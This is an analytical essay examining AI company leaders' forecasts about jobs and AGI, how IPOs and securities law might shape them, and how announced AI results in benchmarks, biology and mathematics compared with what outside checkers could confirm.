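His account also makes Meta's layoffs weaker evidence that AI is replacing people. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) mentions the nearly 8,000 job cuts among recent events that encouraged people who expect AI to destroy office work. But Meta cut these jobs at least partly because it expected agents to deliver gains, which they had not yet done. The restructuring was also meant to help pay for AI infrastructure, on which Meta may spend as much as $145 billion in 2026.

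### Did Altman and Amodei take back their warnings?

Forecasts of job losses depend on what employers and customers do as well as what AI can do. Amodei made the best-known forecast in an interview Axios published on May 28, 2025. He said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030.

A year later, Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune that Amodei and Altman were admitting they had been wrong. The article, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies*, is right about Altman but mostly wrong about Amodei.

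On May 26, 2026, Altman told the head of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", though he thought the risk might still prove real. He did revise his view, but his earlier forecasts had not been apocalyptic. In June 2025 he had said that "a lot of jobs will go away" but that people would keep finding new things to do. That December he called himself "not a long-term jobs doomer" and expected "a painful adjustment" over the next few years, according to Fortune (2026). None of these remarks includes a number or a firm date, so nobody can calculate how far his forecast moved.

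Amodei's supposed retreat was a remark at a May 5 press briefing, reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If AI automates 90% of a job, Amodei said, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. He connected this with the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal, because the engines made coal cheaper to use. But he immediately added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could therefore cause "this big disruption".

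The remark doesn't contradict Amodei's forecast. Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work of 100 junior analysts, so each produces ten times as much. If customers want ten times as much analysis, all 100 keep their jobs. If they want only five times as much, the firm needs 50 analysts, and half the jobs are gone. Either way, Amodei assumes that AI can do 90% of the job, which is a very optimistic claim about capability.

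He had probably paired the job forecast with the 90% example before the briefing. CEOInterviews' *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg interview in which he repeated the forecast about half of entry-level jobs and used the 90% example 13 seconds later. Editing may have brought the two passages closer together. Bloomberg released the interview on June 10 but had filmed at least part of it on April 30. Rogelberg also made the retreat look larger by leaving out "entry-level", which turned a forecast about half of junior office jobs into one about half of all office jobs.

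Amodei still gave a range of one to five years, so his forecast now covered about April 2027 to April 2031. The dates had moved 11 months later in 11 months, a slope of 1. This is a rolling forecast, although two statements are very little evidence of a habit.

Anthropic kept warning about job losses after May 5. In the last week of May, its co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the Vatican of "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale". In June, Amodei wrote that there was "a decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), also from June, discusses AI as a "general substitute for human labor", though the company denied that it was seeking to displace workers. Unlike Altman, who changed his view of how fast jobs would disappear, Amodei only changed his tone, and the change lasted a few weeks.

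### The share offerings

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), and some commentators thought this explained the softer wording. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* described the change as "just in time for billion-dollar IPOs". Chen gives the most detailed version of this explanation in *Altman and Amodei Walked Back the AI Jobs Apocalypse*. He argues that predicting mass job losses helps a company raise money from private investors, because it makes the technology sound enormous, but becomes a legal danger once the company sells shares to the public.

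| Date | Share offerings | Statements about jobs |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | | Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go |
| December 2025 | Anthropic has reportedly hired a law firm to prepare an IPO | Altman: "a painful adjustment" |
| January 2026 | | Amodei: AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" |
| May 2026 | Both companies reportedly plan IPOs within the year | Amodei: the 90% example; Altman: "delighted to be wrong" |
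| June 2026 | Musk's company SpaceX goes public | Amodei: "a decent possibility" of lasting job losses |
| October 2026 | Anthropic announces its plan to go public | |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's shares begin trading | |
| 2027 | Earliest expected date for OpenAI's IPO | |

The report about the law firm appears in Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. Anthropic amended its registration statement, the document US law requires for such a sale, on November 2, 2026. It set a price range on November 10 and a final price of $83 a share on November 18, and trading began the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO on record, and Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares privately to other technology companies.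 Its seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At the offer price, those shares came to about $1.9 billion.

Chen wrote in May that OpenAI had filed its registration statement, but Rogelberg, writing the same week, reported only that the company was preparing an IPO. In November, The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) described OpenAI's listing as still a plan, for 2027 at the earliest.

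### What the law says about forecasts

Under US law, a company planning an IPO generally can't offer its shares to the public until it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and regulators can treat an earlier interview that stirs up interest in the shares as an illegal offer. The company may keep publishing ordinary factual information for its customers, but that exemption doesn't cover forecasts. Another exemption protects most statements the company makes more than 30 days before filing, if they don't mention the offering.

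The law also makes it easier for investors to sue over an IPO. Since 1995, companies already on the stock market have had a "safe harbour" for forecasts. Investors generally can't win damages over a failed forecast if the company labelled it as one and added meaningful warnings, or if they can't show that the speaker knew it was false. Congress excluded IPOs from this protection. People who buy the shares can also sue over a seriously misleading claim in the registration statement without proving the company meant to deceive. A forecast isn't misleading just because it turns out wrong, and courts may dismiss a case if the company warned about the specific risk. Still, a company's lawyers have good reason to delete bold predictions.

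These rules don't support Chen's argument very well. He expects investors to quote the job-loss forecast in a lawsuit over the registration statement, but Amodei made that forecast in an interview with Axios. Investors could cite the interview as evidence, but they would still have to show that the registration statement itself was misleading. Hiding a danger would also be riskier than disclosing it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the part of the registration statement that investors read, that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, according to The Paypers.

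Forecasts that made the product sound too good didn't become more cautious, even though lawyers would worry more about them. Examples are Amodei's forecast of powerful AI in June and Altman's forecast of AGI in August.

The timing is also a poor fit. Amodei issued his January warnings after Anthropic had reportedly hired its law firm, and he returned to the subject in June, closer to the IPO. His softer remark came about five months before the company announced its plans, when the legal limits on publicity were weakest. Altman softened his forecast more than Amodei did, although OpenAI still hasn't gone public. (In May, however, people expected both companies to do so in 2026.)

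An IPO can affect what executives say even where the law doesn't restrict them, because they may want to avoid alarming investors or politicians. Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei had political reasons to sound more hopeful, since Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon and faced a difficult regulatory environment. Those reasons would have existed even without an IPO.

Amodei's future statements will be a better test of whether fear of lawsuits was holding him back. Now that Anthropic is listed, it can use the safe harbour for new forecasts unconnected with the IPO, so he should become bolder if that fear was the reason. Musk's wording fits that pattern, going from "might" in January 2026 to "will" in August, two months after SpaceX's IPO, but his confidence has always varied a great deal.

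### What the job figures showed

Altman's explanation was that the losses hadn't appeared, and independent data support this. Rogelberg cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found that neither the mix of occupations nor the length of unemployment in jobs highly exposed to AI had changed significantly since ChatGPT's launch. Axios cites Stanford researchers who found that the rise in unemployment since 2023 was mostly in the sectors least exposed to AI. Openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed had risen more than 18% in a year, while openings overall had fallen 4.3%. Technology companies laid off more than 115,000 people in the first five months of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025, but Meta's example shows why such numbers can be misleading.

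In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, also reported no significant effect of AI on the US labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it hadn't risen faster among people whose jobs include many tasks that Claude automates. But he found that companies were hiring fewer young people for the most exposed jobs. His reassurance suited Anthropic, which was about to sell shares, but outside researchers had reached much the same conclusion.

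This evidence is a good reason for Altman to revise his view, and it explains the change better than the IPO does. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast, because the five-year period had almost four years left. If the losses were equally likely to come in any of the 48 months between one and five years after his interview, there was only a 2 in 48 chance that they would have come by July 2026. But losses on that scale would probably build up gradually, so the lack of a wider effect should lower confidence in his forecast somewhat.

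McCrory also forecast that AI would not make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. For both this and Amodei's original forecast to come true, AI would have to raise unemployment from about 4% to at least 10% in the 34 months from July 2027 to May 2030, or by about two percentage points a year. This is possible, since US unemployment rose from 5% to 10% in 22 months during the recession that began in December 2007. A long calm before the losses would also not surprise Amodei, who in the Bloomberg interview described living through exponential growth as a long period in which "nothing's happening", until "zoom, it goes crazy".

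## Announced results and what outsiders could confirm

Developers make forecasts, such as Amodei's about entry-level jobs, and also announce what their systems can already do. Outsiders who checked these announcements have often confirmed less than the developers claimed, for varying reasons.

### Test scores

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no earlier model had reached 2%. Epoch AI, the research institute that built FrontierMath, tested the version of o3 released to customers in April 2025 and measured about 10%. The scores probably differed because OpenAI had used an earlier version of o3 with much more computing power, and Epoch used a larger set of problems. OpenAI had mentioned the heavy computing in December, and its chart also showed a lower score close to Epoch's, so the announcement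 wasn't false. But headlines reported the 25% figure, which no customer could reproduce.

The released o3 also did worse than the preview on the ARC-AGI puzzles, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The article also reports that OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public only after the record score. Readers in December 2024 should have been told about the funding, although paying for a test doesn't necessarily improve a developer's score on it.

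In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games. On the day of the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores it had measured itself. Astra got 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with context-management features that OpenAI had designed, which control what the model keeps in view as a game goes on. "Saturates" is true only of the higher score, which shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's own software. The lower score is the one to use for comparing Astra with Claude or Gemini, because the standard harness is the same for every developer's model.

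Sometimes a developer's reported score and an outsider's result are close. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests how well AI agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line. A report by Anthropic gives Astra's score as 57.9%, and Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, got 60%. If the test had 100 tasks, that would be a difference of about two tasks, which could easily be chance. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had a reason to make Astra look weak, yet its figure was only slightly lower. Agreement is easier on a test like this because software grades the answers and anyone with access to the model can repeat the run.

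### Claude's enzyme system

Discoveries are harder to confirm than test scores. Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system*, published on September 23, 2026, and said that Claude had needed "only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

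Days later, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that his team had been studying the same system for four years, according to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*. He said his team had used Anthropic's models regularly for three years and had given them important findings about the enzyme. He worried that the company might have trained later models on this information, in which case Claude would partly have been following his team's work. Anthropic answered that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists couldn't see such records.

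Mestre's account makes it more likely that the system exists, since his team apparently found it independently. Amodei also wrote that a group at Stanford had described a comparable but distinct system. Mestre's account weakens Anthropic's claim that the discovery was new. Anthropic defends the claim on the grounds that nobody had published the system. Publication is the usual standard for priority in science, and Mestre's team still hadn't published. The company had also claimed less than its headline suggests. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, and only the repeats and the extra protein were supposed to be new.

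Outsiders cannot tell whether Claude found the system by itself, which is the most important question for anyone judging AI's capability. They would need to search Claude's training data for the Copenhagen team's findings, and only Anthropic can do that. An easier test would be to have the same agents search for systems that no user has ever discussed with Claude and see how often they find something real.

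Anthropic's paper on the discovery had not been peer reviewed, and nobody yet knows what the system does. Amodei told the UN Security Council on the day of the announcement that the finding was "preliminary" and "may" be a new gene-editing mechanism, but he then predicted "profound progress in the near future" against diseases.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem is to determine whether, according to the equations, a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that a group of about 10,000 agents had proved that it can, finishing 88 hours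 after the effort began. Astra then spent 17 hours translating the argument into Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof.

The agents proved this for a fluid acted on by a smooth outside force. The official problem allows such a force, but Scientific American calls this an "often-ignored" part of the problem, and mathematicians had spent decades trying to find out what happens without one. OpenAI also made a narrower claim in its published proof than on its press call, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

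NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that, two weeks later, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. Much of their confidence came from Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, the statement at the top of the file follows from the axioms of mathematics, provided nobody has added an extra assumption. People still have to check that this statement expresses the problem they wanted to solve. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found no announcement by September 20 that anyone outside OpenAI had made this check for the Navier–Stokes files.

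A successful Lean check also doesn't show that the proof written in English is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave Astra a false proof, which claimed that the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. Astra returned a correct Lean proof that used the right factors, so Lean accepted the translation even though the original proof was wrong.

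Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's files. At one step, the written proof bounds a function using four more derivatives of another function than appear in the result, while the Lean code needs five more, which makes its version of the step weaker. At another step, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* calls the problem "unlikely to be fatal" because Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

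The theorem is probably true, but the written proof still needs peer review. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Institute has said only that the problem is "apparently" solved. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, the institute's rules require publication in an approved outlet and then at least two years of scrutiny. The institute therefore can't formally accept the solution before the end of 2028. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize.

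OpenAI also faced a complaint much like Mestre's. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related equations and alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas. OpenAI denied having seen their work before they released it, but conceded that it couldn't rule out, "while unlikely", that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

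On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed to have solved the problem without an outside force. When Hindustan Times reported the claim, nobody outside their team had confirmed it, and they hadn't yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on. Alpöge posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day, and two Hindustan Times articles disagree about how thoroughly it has been checked. *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified it, while *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that no outsider has yet reported checking that the code states the real problem. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98% or 99% sure that the proof was correct.

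### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next release, on October 6, was far too large for anyone to check quickly. It contained 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Altman posted, "We are entering a new era of discovery now." ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) counted each family as a solved problem, but some families contain only partial solutions. In its notes, OpenAI was more cautious than Altman or ETV Bharat. It described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean version might have problems.

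The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, some to repair a proof and one to update a citation. The seventeen make up 2.4% of the release, which is a poor estimate of the error rate because hardly anyone could have read the rest in a day.

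It isn't clear who noticed the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If an internal audit could find such an error within a day, OpenAI could have run it before publishing.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, software has checked about 156, and people must check the other 216 or so. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Lean coverage is also uneven. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven that seemed relevant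 and only one that was formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reported that OpenAI's independent advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results, but the group said its involvement was not a validation. OpenAI also claimed that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Sutherland, whom Engadget quotes, would treat this claim as unverified until people can use the model and replicate the results.

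OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had given the model, a number developers usually leave out. It was roughly 4,000, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family of manuscripts represents one of these problems, the model produced something worth publishing for about 9% of them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, which would show what kinds of problem the model can't yet solve.

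OpenAI withheld the entire proof of its next major claim from the public. On October 26 it announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which describes the forces inside atoms. Proving its existence is part of another of the Clay Institute's seven problems. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said on November 10 that they were satisfied the Lean code matched the problem, but they didn't claim to fully understand the written proof.

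Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, disputes that this is progress on the official problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes a passage from the problem's official description that excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory. The quotation is hard to argue with, and Lean can't settle the disagreement, which is about what statement counts as progress on the problem. OpenAI had also claimed "completions of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles. The committee released the remaining material in late November, after much criticism. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that the model's construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. If he is right, OpenAI's description was wrong, and anyone checking it against the proof would have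 noticed at once, but for a month nobody outside the committee could see the proof.

### Amodei's essay and the Opus 5.5 system card

Anthropic gave two different impressions of the pace of AI progress in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12), Amodei wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since the summer. Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, a technical report on the model's abilities and risks. In the card, the company reported finding no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

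Both could be true, because progress can become much faster without doubling. Amodei told Patel that the speed-up from coding models had grown from about 5% to 15–20% in six months. If it grew by the same factor over the next six, it would have reached 45–80% by late summer. Many people would call that drastic, but it is less than the 100% needed for a doubling.

The causes may also differ. Suppose progress ran at 2.4 times its spring rate because more chips made it 1.5 times as fast and AI's own work made it 1.6 times as fast. The rate of progress would have more than doubled, but AI's work alone would not have doubled it. A jump that began in the summer had lasted only about three months when the card came out, so Anthropic could reasonably decline to call it sustained. Amodei was also writing about AI in general, including OpenAI's models, whereas Anthropic can measure the causes of progress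 only in its own laboratory.

The card is more useful to someone tracking Anthropic's claims because a doubling is a definite threshold. Anthropic can report in next year's card whether it has reached that threshold, whereas "drastically faster" is too vague to prove false. A company also has time to check a technical report before publishing it, while an executive in an interview has to answer on the spot. Anthropic's submission to the White House was likewise more cautious than its web post, and its official figure for AI-written code was lower than some employees claimed.

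But technical documents can be biased too. Anthropic had a reason to sound alarmed in the essay, because rapid progress supported its argument for slowing down. It also had a reason to be conservative in the card, because finding that AI had doubled the pace of research could oblige it to adopt stricter safeguards. Outsiders can't check the card's conclusion because the evidence is internal. Technical language doesn't make a claim accurate either, as the mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code shows. Technical documents deserve more trust when they define their terms and describe their methods. Otherwise they may be no better than interviews. Even with a definition, OpenAI could announce its research intern on schedule partly because it had written that definition itself.

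### Have the gaps widened since 2024?

The test scores show no clear trend. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's figure for o3 was about 15 percentage points above Epoch's, or 2.5 times as high. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score with OpenAI's features was 37 points above its standard score, but only 1.6 times as high. The gap grew in points but shrank as a ratio. The Terminal-Bench scores, from the same year as Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores, hardly differ.

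OpenAI's claims about mathematics are slightly better for tracking change over time, because they come from one company and concern one field. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that AI had solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the solutions had already been published. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, documented the mistake. He helped verify a new proof from OpenAI in May 2026, according to the news site Tech Jack Solutions.

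First Proof, a challenge in which eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems, took place between those two episodes. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that OpenAI said five of its proofs were likely to be correct in one statement and six in another, and that mathematicians found possible gaps in at least one of the six. The organisers had tried models that were already available, which confidently produced proofs of all ten problems, but only two of the proofs were correct.

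In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included a Lean version of each of its ten solutions, but Willison (2026) noticed that it didn't mention how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. Two months later, OpenAI gave the number of attempts but released hundreds of results without Lean versions.

| Date | Announcement | What outsiders found |
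|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 solves over 25% of FrontierMath | About 10% for the released model |
| October 2025 | AI solves open Erdős problems | Solutions already in the literature |
| February 2026 | Five or six of ten First Proof solutions likely correct | Possible holes in at least one |
| September 2026 | Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% on the standard harness, 99.9% with OpenAI's features |
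| September 2026 | Astra scores 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (Anthropic's figure) | 60% |
| September 2026 | AI solves Navier–Stokes | Theorem probably true; written proof doesn't match the Lean code |
| September 2026 | Claude discovers an enzyme system | Another team says it already knew the system |
| October 2026 | 722 mathematical manuscripts | Three withdrawn; most main results not formally checked |
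| October 2026 | AI proves that Yang–Mills theory exists | Committee accepts the proof; Woit says it doesn't meet the official standard |

OpenAI's mathematical results have probably become more reliable since October 2025, because a Lean proof is much stronger evidence than an executive's announcement. But its claims about how the model got those results have become harder to check. Epoch could test o3 four months after the announcement, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can give the unreleased model the same prompt and see whether it finds the same proof. A mathematician can accept the theorem without knowing how much help the model had, but anyone assessing the model's capability needs to know that too.

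The cases in the table can't show a trend, since most of them became well known because someone objected. An announcement that an outsider confirmed would rarely make the news. A fair comparison over time would need a random sample from a complete list of each developer's announcements since 2024. Testers would use the same test each year and run it with the model version, software and amount of computing power that the developer used. They would also have to count the announcements they couldn't check, because otherwise a developer could improve its record by withholding what testers need.

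If the gap between the scores developers announce and the scores outsiders measure typically varies by about 10 percentage points from one announcement to the next, a study would need about 63 announcements from each of two years to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point increase in the average gap. Developers may not publish that many comparable scores in a year, so only a much larger change could be detected reliably.

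Epoch AI has designed a mathematics test that avoids several of these problems. Epoch states each open conjecture in Lean beforehand, and the model must prove the conjecture or its negation. The developer can't change the question afterwards or leave out the model's failures, and people can check that the Lean statement matches the real problem before anyone has an answer to promote.

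## How developers' forecasts compare with those of outsiders

Until the dates forecast for AGI arrive, the best way to test AI company leaders' forecasts is to check whether people with no AI company to promote changed their own forecasts at the same times, and by how much.

### FutureSearch's fifteen forecasters

*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a blog post by the forecasting company FutureSearch, made this comparison in spring 2026. It charts the forecasts of thirteen people, the forecasting website Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. Each had published at least two precise forecasts, with confidence intervals, of roughly the same event: AI becoming able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The author admits that this definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. Requiring two precise forecasts excludes most famous people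 in AI, who rarely give precise dates or revise them. The chart includes Amodei and Hassabis but not Musk, Altman or Zuckerberg.

Most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, however, Metaculus, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, all moved to later dates. Only Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, moved to an earlier one. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026, including FutureSearch, moved it earlier. Because several outsiders also moved to later dates in 2025, Amodei's change that year needs no explanation specific to Anthropic.

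The chart is rough. It rounds the forecasts to four points in time, so some of its "late 2025" forecasts date from January 2026, about when the direction changed again. "Everyone who revised" leaves out people who saw the same news and kept their date. The thirteen forecasters other than Amodei and Hassabis also didn't form their opinions independently, since three of them wrote *AI 2027* together and most of them probably read one another's work.

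Outsiders also seem to revise their forecasts in the same direction several times in a row, which breaks the martingale rule that forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. FutureSearch's author knows the rule but admits, "I kind of feel like I know what direction I'm going to update next". If people without a product to sell do this, a developer moving its forecast earlier several times in a row is weak evidence of a commercial motive.

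### Why Metaculus seems to disagree

One Metaculus series appears to contradict FutureSearch's chart. The median forecast date for "weakly general AI" was April 2027 in August 2025 and August 2028 in July 2026. It moved 16 months later in 11 months, a slope of about 1.5, so the expected wait grew from 20 months to 25. During part of that period, everyone on the chart who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

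The two results can both be right, because comparing forecasts from two dates misses any changes in between. Metaculus also asks about a stronger "first general AI system". According to 80,000 Hours, the median for that question was July 2031 at the start of 2025 and November 2033 about a year later. By July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on AGI gave October 2032. The first and last forecasts differ by only 15 months, but the median had moved more than two years later and then about one year earlier. The median for the weaker question may have moved in the same way.

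The median date would also have slipped 11 months in that time if the monthly chance of success had stayed constant, so only five of the 16 months reflect growing doubt. And forecasters were asked when a single system will pass a set of tests, not when AI will be able to do most cognitive work. The tests include a form of Turing test and an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the system must learn from limited play. Forecasters can become more impressed by AI and still push this date back if they doubt that anyone will bother to put one system through all the tests.

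### A survey that was open when o3 arrived

A survey that happened to be open when OpenAI announced o3 provides a better test of how one event affects outsiders' forecasts. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts from 421 respondents between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, could therefore compare the answers given before the announcement with those given after it. In one question, respondents forecast the best score that any model would reach on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. The organisers credited o3 with about 24%.

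The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast made before o3 was around 30% too low and the median made after it was around 10% too high. (These must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's 24% had already beaten the earlier median.) The median forecast thus rose from roughly 10% to roughly 50%, about a third more than the 30-point rise needed to match the actual score.

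The median of all the answers, 40%, was close to the actual score partly by luck, because one group's forecasts were much too low and another's were somewhat too high. An Epoch AI analyst also forecast too high. In May 2025 he expected a score clearly above 50%, and he later thought he had read too much into o3.

OpenAI's announcement may have caused some of the excess. Epoch AI's best measurement of o3 was about 19%, so respondents who started from 24% started about five points too high. Outsiders learn about a new model partly from the company that made it, so the company's exaggerations can raise their forecasts. Subtracting their reaction from an executive's would then remove some of the optimism that the comparison is meant to measure.

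The respondents had no obvious reason to promote OpenAI, but they weren't typical members of the public. 73% reported experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected AI to beat people at every task by 2030. The before and after groups were also different people. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) mentions that well-known researchers shared their own forecasts, which may have attracted their followers. If more optimistic people joined late, that explains some of the jump from 10% to 50%, but the jump is too large for that to be the main cause.

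### Asking the same people again

Researchers can avoid that problem by asking the same people twice. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) did this in *Forecasting AI Progress*, and they believe theirs was the first such survey about AI. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 researchers who had answered a 2016 survey, and they could match the answers of 49. The group's date for a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2062 to 2076. That is a shift of 14 years in a little over three, a slope of about 4, though with so few people the change wasn't statistically significant. A new, larger sample gave 2060, close to the whole 2016 sample's date of 2058.

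In those three years researchers became much more optimistic about nearer achievements. In 2016 they gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they gave it the same chance by 2034. Optimism about the next few years can evidently grow while the expected date for human-level AI stays the same or moves later, so an executive who sounds excited after a launch may not have changed her AGI forecast.

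The large shift came with ChatGPT and GPT-4. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between surveys in 2022 and 2023. No developer's leader has moved a forecast that far in so short a time, and they could hardly have done so, because dates such as Legg's 2028 were already too near to move 13 years earlier.

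The Forecasting Research Institute has followed a panel of experts from industry, academia and policy since 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Its 339 members answer precise questions every month. The median expert predicted that by 2030 AI would assist with 18% of working hours in the United States and use 7% of the country's electricity. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events.

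Its *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, from June 2026, compares what the same people said in the first and eighth rounds about how important a technology AI will be. The share of experts who thought it would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common answer changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". Both groups came to expect larger effects during the same months in which Hassabis was becoming more confident. Even so, the median expert expected AGI only by 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Under the question's rules, AGI has arrived only once most of the panel agrees that it has.

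### Who has been more accurate?

In 2025, Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* compared forecasts by Amodei, Musk and Altman with a study of expert opinion. The two differed, but the difference didn't show which side was wrong.

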